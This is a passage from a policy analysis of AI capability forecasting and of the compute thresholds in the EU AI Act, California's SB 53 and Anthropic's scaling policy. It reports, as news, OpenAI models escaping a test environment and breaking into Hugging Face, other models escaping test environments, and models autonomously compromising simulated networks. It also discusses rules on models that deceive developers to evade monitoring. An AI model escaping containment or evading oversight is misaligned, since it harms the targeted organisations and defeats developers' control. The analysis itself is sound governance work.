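where p is the share of answers the model gets right. This produces an S-shaped curve. For example, if the left side rises by 1.5 at each step up in scale, a model family that starts at 1% will go to 4%, 17%, 48% and 80%. Someone who saw only the second and fifth models would report a jump from 4% to 80%.

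Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² operations, then predicted the scores of 30 stronger models on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The predictions were good even where the weaker models did only slightly better than guessing, and much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. In May 2024 the researchers also published forecasts for models that did not exist yet. By September they could check these against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with several hundred times as much compute as the largest model in the original fit. Because they had published the curves first, they could not have chosen them to suit the new results.

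But the method predicts a model's score on a difficult test from its scores on easier ones, so the model must already be trained. The method can't, by itself, forecast what next year's model will do. For that, a developer would first have to predict the easy scores from compute, which works within a model family only while the training methods stay much the same. The evidence on agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, is also thin. Ruan and colleagues predicted the scores of the strongest models from weaker ones, but the strongest models were just GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

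### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues studied the hardest case, in which every available model still scores no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They measured this shift for different numbers of examples, then extrapolated to predict when the ability would appear in models given only a few examples in the prompt.

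They described performance with a line that stays flat and then bends upward:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's training error, B is the score from guessing, and A is the slope after the bend. The ability starts to appear when L falls to E. Fine-tuning changes E according to

E = k × (log D)ᵃ + c

where D is the number of examples, and k, a and c are constants that the researchers fitted along with A and B.

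They used saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model for the fit and checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the predicted value of E was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the most advanced copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU exam questions, the forecast worked using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 times for math word problems, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a test of common sense.

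In the illustrative scaling law from the first section, where each tenfold increase in compute cuts training error by 11%, a forecast error of 0.1 can correspond to a nearly threefold difference in compute, the amount needed to go from a training error of 2.0 to 1.9. A forecast could therefore count as successful and still be wrong by almost as much as its lead. Many of the actual forecast errors were much smaller than 0.1. When the method's forecasts were uncertain, they mostly allowed for the ability arriving later than predicted. On the math problems, one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

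Snell and colleagues also attempted a harder forecast: how large Meta's Llama 2 models would have to be to start solving problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The existing models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because there is no Llama 2 model of that size.

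To forecast a dangerous ability by fine-tuning, a developer would have to train a model on perhaps a few hundred good examples of the dangerous task. This would deliberately create a weak version of the ability the developer hopes to avoid, so it requires tight security. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may help less when a task combines many different skills, which is true of most of the abilities that worry regulators.

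### Estimating rare behavior in wide use

A finished model can also surprise its developer because so many people use it. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a million requests will produce about ten such answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that the model would give the harmful response to each test request, even if it never does so during the test. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so the researchers can extend the pattern to a much larger number. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, on behaviors that included help with dangerous chemistry.

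This is one of the few methods that researchers have tried on harmful behavior itself. But it covers a single finished model and gives no information about the next one. It also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, so the forecast would not cover a trick that someone invents after release.

### METR's time horizons

The trend that now receives the most attention tracks ability over time instead of against compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to the models. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it was as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities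 are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth has been regular enough to look like a law, but the doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A horizon that doubles every 210 days grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold.

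A regulator who started from one hour in March 2025 and applied the 210-day doubling time would have forecast about seven and a half hours for November 2026, and would have expected the 27-hour mark about 13 months later than it came. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but it gives a fair idea of how late a warning could be when it rests on a trend widely considered well established.

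The pace may be changing again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research.

METR's time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace.

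The same multiple of task length can also be a harder step for models at some lengths than at others. Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may be due more to this unevenness in the scale than to better models.

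It is also unclear how far the trend applies outside software. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train directly on them. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Many real tasks are messier than test tasks, so a regulator who took the trend as a forecast of all work would expect far too much from AI.

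### The UK institute's simulated networks

The record in cybersecurity looks much less regular. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated computer networks and tests whether models can break into them without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a corporate network simulation in 2 of 10 attempts (*AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

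The institute then built harder networks. On the hardest, Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody defended the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

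The institute did not predict this. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the Zero Energy test, which took five months to build, "to hold for a lot longer", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Thesis9 reports that the institute had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year. METR's trend might have been a reason to doubt that the test would last, since time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about 2.6-fold in the five months it takes to build such a test.

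Going from no successes to a perfect record does not prove that the ability jumped. Suppose Sol also had 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 22% would fail all 12 about one time in 20, and a model with a true rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 equally often. The true rate could therefore have risen from about one in five to about four in five, which is fast but compatible with an S-shaped curve. The institute also acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompting. Since Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, the two models may also differ in price range as well as generation.

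### Would partial progress have given warning?

An evaluator who records only whether a model finished loses most of the information in a failed run. The institute divided one task, The Last Ones, into 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators score progress by milestone over five separate runs per model. To see what milestone scoring could add, suppose a model has the same chance of passing each milestone and stops at its first failure.

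| Chance of passing each milestone | Chance of finishing | Average milestones passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 4% | 2.2 |
| 85% | 23% | 4.4 |
| 95% | 63% | 7.0 |
| 99% | 91% | 8.6 |

With only ten runs, a model in either of the first two rows will usually fail every time, but the one in the second row gets more than twice as far on average. If several successive models moved down this table, an evaluator would see average progress rising well before any of them completed the task.

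The warning fails if one milestone is much harder than the others. Every run then stops at the same place, the average stays flat from one model to the next, and the success rate jumps once a model gets past that milestone. This may have happened with Zero Energy. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its simulations before. If breaking into the network required that kind of original research, progress on the earlier parts would have shown that Sol was close, but not when a model would manage the rest. An evaluator can check for this by looking at where runs stop. Stopping points spread over many milestones suggest gradual improvement. If most runs stop at one milestone, the models may lack a particular skill, which the evaluator can then test separately.

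Zero Energy is harder to score this way because it has no planted route and so no fixed list of steps. Evaluators could still record how much of the network a model controlled when it stopped. They could also rerun a failing model with, say, ten times the computation. If Sol had succeeded with the extra computation, the institute would have had good reason to expect a stronger model to succeed with the usual amount.

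Cost remains informative after the success rate reaches 100%. The two Astra models are indistinguishable by success rate, but Constantin reports that the median successful run fell from $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. A 60% drop in the cost of an attack meaningfully changes the risk to a network's owner.

### Which quantities can be forecast, and how far ahead

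The time horizon combines a large set of tasks, while Zero Energy is a single task. Forecasters do much better with combined measures than with single tasks, as Owen found with BIG-Bench. They also do better with abilities that have already begun to appear.

| What is forecast | Longest tested range | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on problems that small models sometimes solve | 1,000 times more compute | Small, on selected problems |
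| Average score over many tasks | 10 times more compute | About 6 percentage points |
| Score on one task | 10 times more compute | About 18 percentage points |
| Score on a hard test, given a trained model's scores on easier ones | Models several hundred times larger in compute | Well below that of forecasts from compute alone |
| Point at which an exam skill first appears | 1.9 to 4.3 times more compute | Up to about threefold in compute |
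| Rare harmful answers from a finished model | 1,000 times more requests | Depends on how well the test requests match real use |
| Software time horizon | About 20 months | Too low by a factor of 3 to 4 if based on the historical doubling time of 210 days |
| First success at a difficult, many-stage attack | No successful forecast | The UK institute expected it much later |

The fifth and eighth rows matter most for rules about dangerous abilities, and their results are the weakest. The best result for an ability that no model yet shows is a forecast made about a fourfold increase in compute before the ability appears, and it comes from exam questions and relatively small models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows fourfold a year, so that lead would give about a year's notice at best. The notice would be shorter if better training methods made the ability appear sooner,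 as they increasingly do.

The recent errors were also all underestimates of progress. Time horizons grew faster than their historical trend, and the UK institute repeatedly revised its forecasts upward. These are only two cases, and progress could slow. For now, though, a regulator given a forecast date for a cyber ability should plan for the ability to arrive earlier.

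## What do the compute thresholds in law assume?

Nobody can yet reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so legislators who want to regulate a model before it does harm need something they can measure in advance. The European Union and California both chose training compute, with thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", chiefly models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against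 theft.

The Commission can depart from the threshold in either direction. A developer whose model is above it may argue, with evidence, that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should weigh, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider.

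California's threshold is higher, and its law has no designation route. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any company that trains one must publish a basic report when it releases the model and tell the state about certain serious incidents. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

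According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have enacted laws with the same main elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same 10²⁶ figure and added a minimum training cost. The governor later signed an amended version. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while SB 53 normally gives them 15 days.

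| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Other tests | Models below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer can rebut the presumption | Commission can designate them |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Incident reports are voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act, text of June 2025 | 10²⁶ | $100 million training cost | Covered if distilled from a covered model at a cost above $5 million |
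| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ | Separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences | Not covered |

*Distillation*, in the New York row, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, one.

Developers also have to know which operations to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, found no agreed standard. Researchers' published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the initial stage of training. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data. A model's legal total can therefore be higher than outsiders' estimates.

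### What a single number takes for granted

A compute threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones only if more compute brings more ability and the same amount of compute gives roughly the same ability from year to year. Models below the threshold must also pose little danger, and the same threshold must work for every dangerous ability. How well these conditions hold depends on whether abilities appear abruptly or smoothly.

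| Assumption | If abilities appear smoothly | If abilities appear abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| More compute brings more ability | Holds on average among models trained in similar ways | Holds on average, but a small increase can make a large difference |
| The same compute keeps buying the same ability | Fails gradually as training methods improve | Fails suddenly when a better method moves a jump below the threshold |
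| Models below the threshold pose little danger | Fails just below the threshold if models just above it are dangerous | Holds only if every dangerous jump happens above the threshold |
| One number suits every ability | Fails, because abilities reach dangerous levels at different scales | Fails, because abilities jump at different scales |

Suppose a model's success rate on a dangerous task rises by 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations would score about four points lower than one trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵, yet the EU presumption would apply only to the second model.

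Suppose instead that the ability appears all at once at 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Every model between that point and the threshold has the full ability but falls outside the presumption. If the jump comes at 2 × 10²⁵, the same threshold works well.

The Commission's explanation of its figure fits better with the view that abilities appear abruptly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) quotes the Commission as saying that the abilities of models above the threshold were "not yet well enough understood". The 10²⁵ figure was roughly the most compute anyone had used to train a model at the time. If larger models may do things that smaller ones could not do at all, it makes sense to examine every model above that level. The law journal article defends compute thresholds partly for this reason, describing "occasional surprising leaps" in ability as compute grows.

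But that edge moves. Once developers and regulators have studied many models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, crossing that threshold is no longer a good reason to call a new model poorly understood. A new method may also give a model below the threshold abilities that nobody has seen before.

The EU and California treat danger below the threshold differently. The Commission can designate smaller models, so the EU assumes only that dangerous ones will be rare enough to handle case by case and that someone will notice them in time. California's legislators excluded smaller models to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis, and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million for the same reason. But they wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the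 future and may then need additional legislation.

The revenue test also assumes that the most dangerous models will come from companies with large sales. A new company with wealthy investors and few customers could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations and still have no duty to publish a safety framework. Whether abilities appear abruptly or smoothly makes no difference here, because revenue measures how well a company can afford regulation.

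The assumption that one threshold suits every ability is the easiest to reject. The jumps in ability that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022 began at between about 9 × 10¹⁹ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the highest starting point was about 28,000 times the lowest. The revoked US executive order partly allowed for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences. A single threshold can still work if it is below the scale at which the earliest dangerous ability appears, but it will then cover many harmless models.

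### Better methods lower the compute an ability needs

The clearest test of the assumption that the same compute keeps producing the same ability comes from Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, some of them much less. They included models that advanced the frontier of AI ability, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the totals include reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. These models therefore fall outside SB 53's definition even though the law counts that later work.

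McCandlish was talking about most of the models, and the exceptions may be the strongest ones. A commenter replying to backslashN thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, SB 53 covers the company's most powerful models but misses some that are nearly as powerful. The missed models would still matter, because the law's stated purpose is to warn the public about risks from the most advanced systems.

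McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently.

Estimates differ on how quickly algorithms improve. The law journal article cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling time of 16 months. An ability that needed 10²⁶ operations when California enacted its law in September 2025 would need only 10²⁵ by about March 2028 on the faster estimate, or early 2030 on the slower one. On the faster estimate, a developer in December 2026 needs only 10²⁴ operations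 to match a model that took 10²⁵ when the EU adopted its Act in June 2024.

The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned instead that SB 53 would gradually cover more developers, because more models would cross the threshold as companies spent more on computing. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded it. Rising budgets can push more models over the threshold while better methods let capable models stay under it, so the law can cover more models each year and still miss more of the dangerous ones. The Reason Foundation, which likes the law's narrow scope, similarly argues that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models and still catch inefficient older ones.

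More efficient training methods would weaken a compute threshold faster if abilities appear abruptly. Suppose an ability jumps at 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations with the methods of 2025. A method three times as efficient moves the jump to 5 × 10²⁵, so models below California's threshold can gain the whole ability at once. If the ability rises smoothly, the same improvement makes models just below the threshold somewhat stronger, and a regulator who tests a few of them each year could see the change.

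OpenAI's data also show faster progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the prediction error of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Since early 2026, the error has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. But the paper's graph plots error against time, so it doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of more training compute, which may also have risen quickly.

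### Distillation and training after pre-training

Distillation also weakens the link between compute and ability. A developer can use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, have it write answers to millions of problems, and train a much smaller model on those answers. Training the smaller model may take only 10²⁴ operations.

The EU counts the compute used to generate the artificial data, but this adds little. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so a 100-billion-parameter model can generate a trillion tokens with about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 2% of the EU threshold. The EU's list of what counts does not mention the much larger amount of compute used to train the model that generated the data. SB 53's definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation, whereas the New York text of June 2025 did.

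The EU and California both count the computation used for reinforcement learning, but an operation used there can add much more ability than one used in pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same prediction error after pre-training, but their overall capability scores were 127 and 149 respectively, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that, in general, the error left after pre-training does not depend on reinforcement learning.

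Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 10% for reinforcement learning. The total is 6.6 × 10²⁵, well under California's threshold, although the second stage may have turned an ordinary model into a leading one. Abrupt gains may also be most likely during reinforcement learning, because a model learns little from a hard problem until it begins to solve it. The training that produced such a gain would add little to the total that the law counts.

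Neither the EU nor California counts the computation a model uses when it answers. A customer who lets a model reason ten times as long about each problem may get results the developer never saw in testing, even though the training total stays the same. This computation would be hard to count because nobody knows in advance how much customers will use.

### Hooker's objection and the case for a first filter

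Some critics think compute was never a good basis for these rules. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research group Cohere For AI, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Hooker also argued that policymakers who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. The forecasting record for individual tasks supports that last point.

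Cohere, an AI developer that such rules could affect, summarized the essay for policymakers. According to the summary, compute is an unreliable guide to ability, because cleaner data, better model designs and later training also matter, and ability is an unreliable guide to risk, which also depends on who uses the model, what they use it for, and what safeguards the developer has added. Cohere also warns that companies may manipulate their compute totals instead of making models safer, and that distant dangers may distract regulators from present ones.

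Its most striking evidence is that Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many. But the gap in compute was much smaller than the gap in size, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which is still good evidence against a fixed link between compute and ability. Both models were also well below 10²⁵ operations, so neither law would have classed the weaker one as more dangerous.

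Heim and Koessler agree with much of this criticism but still defend thresholds. They treat compute as a first filter, which can be crude if better tests follow, and not as a measure of danger. Compute also has practical advantages over those tests. The law journal article notes that developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it afterward, and that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. A test of dangerous abilities needs a trained model, so a regulator can't use it to decide which training runs to watch.

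The laws mostly use compute as a filter. California does not require a developer that crosses 10²⁶ operations to install any particular safeguard. A large developer must state in its framework how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do about the results. The EU's duties also begin with evaluation.

This defense works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous models below it. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year. Ten are above the threshold, and four of those are dangerous. Testing all ten clears the six harmless ones, with some wasted effort. But if a fifth dangerous model is below the threshold, it never gets the tests that would have caught it, and improving those tests doesn't help. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this second mistake is becoming more common with a threshold of 10²⁶. A lower threshold would help for a while, and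 the EU's designation route helps if the Commission uses it quickly.

Hooker's argument is therefore strongest against a fixed, high threshold with no way to cover models below it. SB 53 fits that description more closely than the AI Act does. The argument is a weaker reason to drop compute altogether, and Cohere's own suggestions include thresholds that change over time and other measures used alongside compute.

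This problem is harder for international agreements. backslashN worries that several proposed treaties depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and that if leading models need less compute than expected, a secret project could build one without a cluster large enough to be noticed. A national regulator can ask a developer for test results when compute is a misleading measure of a model's abilities, but treaty inspectors looking for an undeclared project have no developer to ask.

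### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the break-in fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. The state said that the incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That phrase could refer to compute or to the amount of harm.

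According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on a compute threshold alone. That could be part of the explanation, since SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models and encourages them for others. But developers usually keep secret how much compute they use for training, so outsiders can't tell whether the two models exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

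The text of the law contains another obstacle. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage;
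- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or injury;
- deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

A break-in that hurts nobody and does limited damage does not fit any of the first three, however much compute the model used. The fourth needs no injury, but an escape from a test environment may still not qualify. A model can escape through a technical flaw without deceiving its developer, and someone would also have to show that the escape materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

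The harm requirements were therefore probably enough to exclude the incident, and the compute threshold may have been a second reason. Only lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would probably not have made OpenAI report it. OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Neither change requires a new compute figure. OpenAI has its own interests here, but its proposal addresses what happened more directly than a lower threshold would.

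The harm requirements also fit poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. A break-in that causes little harm is valuable evidence because it reveals a dangerous ability before anyone uses it to cause serious damage. The compute threshold is also harder to justify for incident reports than for testing. A regulator needs a rough way to guess which models deserve attention before they have done anything. Once a model has broken into another company's systems, its training compute adds little to what the regulator already knows.

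California's government published its own proposals on November 18, 2026, after what it described as dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also expand incident reporting, require plans for shutting models down, and gain the power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The governor's list of main recommendations includes no new compute threshold. Testing during training would cover models like the two that broke into Hugging Face before their release, and broader incident reporting could cover a break-in that injured nobody. If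 the baseline standards apply to every company, they would cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which falls just short of California's current threshold.

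## What do company safety frameworks assume?

California's SB 53 lets large developers decide in their safety frameworks when to test a model and how far below a dangerous level of ability to set the alert. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Anthropic's policy is the best place to see how a company's expectations about the growth of abilities shape its testing schedule, because the company has revised it eight times and recorded its reasons.

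### A fixed step and a fixed buffer

Anthropic (2023) modeled its first policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. An AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. An ASL-3 model could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level had its own security measures, and Anthropic promised to pause training before a model needed stronger measures than those in place.

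The company would test for the next level each time effective compute rose fourfold, even partway through a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to have the tests raise an alert at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous.

Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, and the buffer sets the alert at 10. A test at 9 units does not trigger the alert, but the next test, at 36, does so before the ability becomes dangerous. This works only if models already show part of the ability at 10 units. If they show nothing until 50, the tests at 9 and 36 both find nothing, and the next test is not due until 144, by which point the ability is already dangerous.

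Testing at set compute steps assumes that little changes between tests, and the buffer assumes that a dangerous ability shows some sign well in advance. Both assumptions are reasonable for abilities that rise smoothly. For an ability that no model yet shows, a sixfold buffer requires predicting further ahead than the 4.3 times that Snell and colleagues managed with exam skills.

Another weakness was that Anthropic planned to measure effective compute by a model's average error on a set of test data. If that average doesn't show jumps in narrow abilities, as Michaud and colleagues' theory implies, a model could gain a dangerous ability well before the next fourfold step in effective compute.

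Anthropic prepared for the buffer to fail. If a model passed the next level during training, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them. The company would then change the policy to prevent a repeat, for example by testing more often. It also expected that more dangerous levels might require testing at every doubling of effective compute.

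### Forecasts instead of a buffer

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure for its buffer. It explained in its change log that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. The company was relying on abilities to improve smoothly, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

It also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test more often but less well. The last round under the old rule finished three days late. Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Such omissions can use up a safety margin unnoticed, because the model is closer to the threshold than one would judge from its score.

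The fourfold step remained, and informal forecasts replaced the buffer. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, evaluators estimated how much a model's results would improve before the next full round of tests. Such a forecast needs a score above zero to start from, and it depends on smooth progress even more than the buffer did.

Two other rules made version 2.2 more cautious. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. This default protects against an abrupt gain better than forecasting does, because Anthropic would have to apply stronger safeguards even when it was merely unsure. And if a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until the safeguards were ready.

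Anthropic chose the six-month interval as a stopgap because it had no metric for the effect of improvements made after pre-training. A calendar trigger assumes steady progress, but progress has sped up. METR's time horizons roughly doubled over six months in 2024, and by November 2026 they were more than tripling over the same period.

### "Significantly more capable"

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the company's next threshold for AI research. But it acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

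Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced most of the scheme. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those already analyzed. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, the analysis is due within 30 days of that judgment. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

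A judgment has two advantages over a compute multiple. It can reflect gains from reinforcement learning or distillation, which add little to a compute total. And because Anthropic compares a model with ones it has already analyzed, several small improvements can together require a new analysis.

But the trigger works only if somebody notices the change. The 30 days begin when Anthropic decides that an internal model is riskier, however long staff have been using it. Comparing models on overall capability can also miss a jump in one narrow ability, since a model may be much better than its predecessor at one dangerous task but no stronger on average.

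The Risk Report of August 2026 covered two unreleased models, and Anthropic's staff were already using the stronger one, Model 2, heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement, but a smaller leap than its earlier Mythos Preview, which could find severe software vulnerabilities automatically. So by Anthropic's own account, some new models improve much more than others. If a leap like Mythos Preview comes just after a Risk Report, the next scheduled report will be months away, and protection until then will depend entirely on the extra analysis.

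Williams and Freund still consider the coverage of internal models a meaningful step forward, because a model can be dangerous before release and no other leading company explained its decisions about such models in a structured way. They are less happy that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

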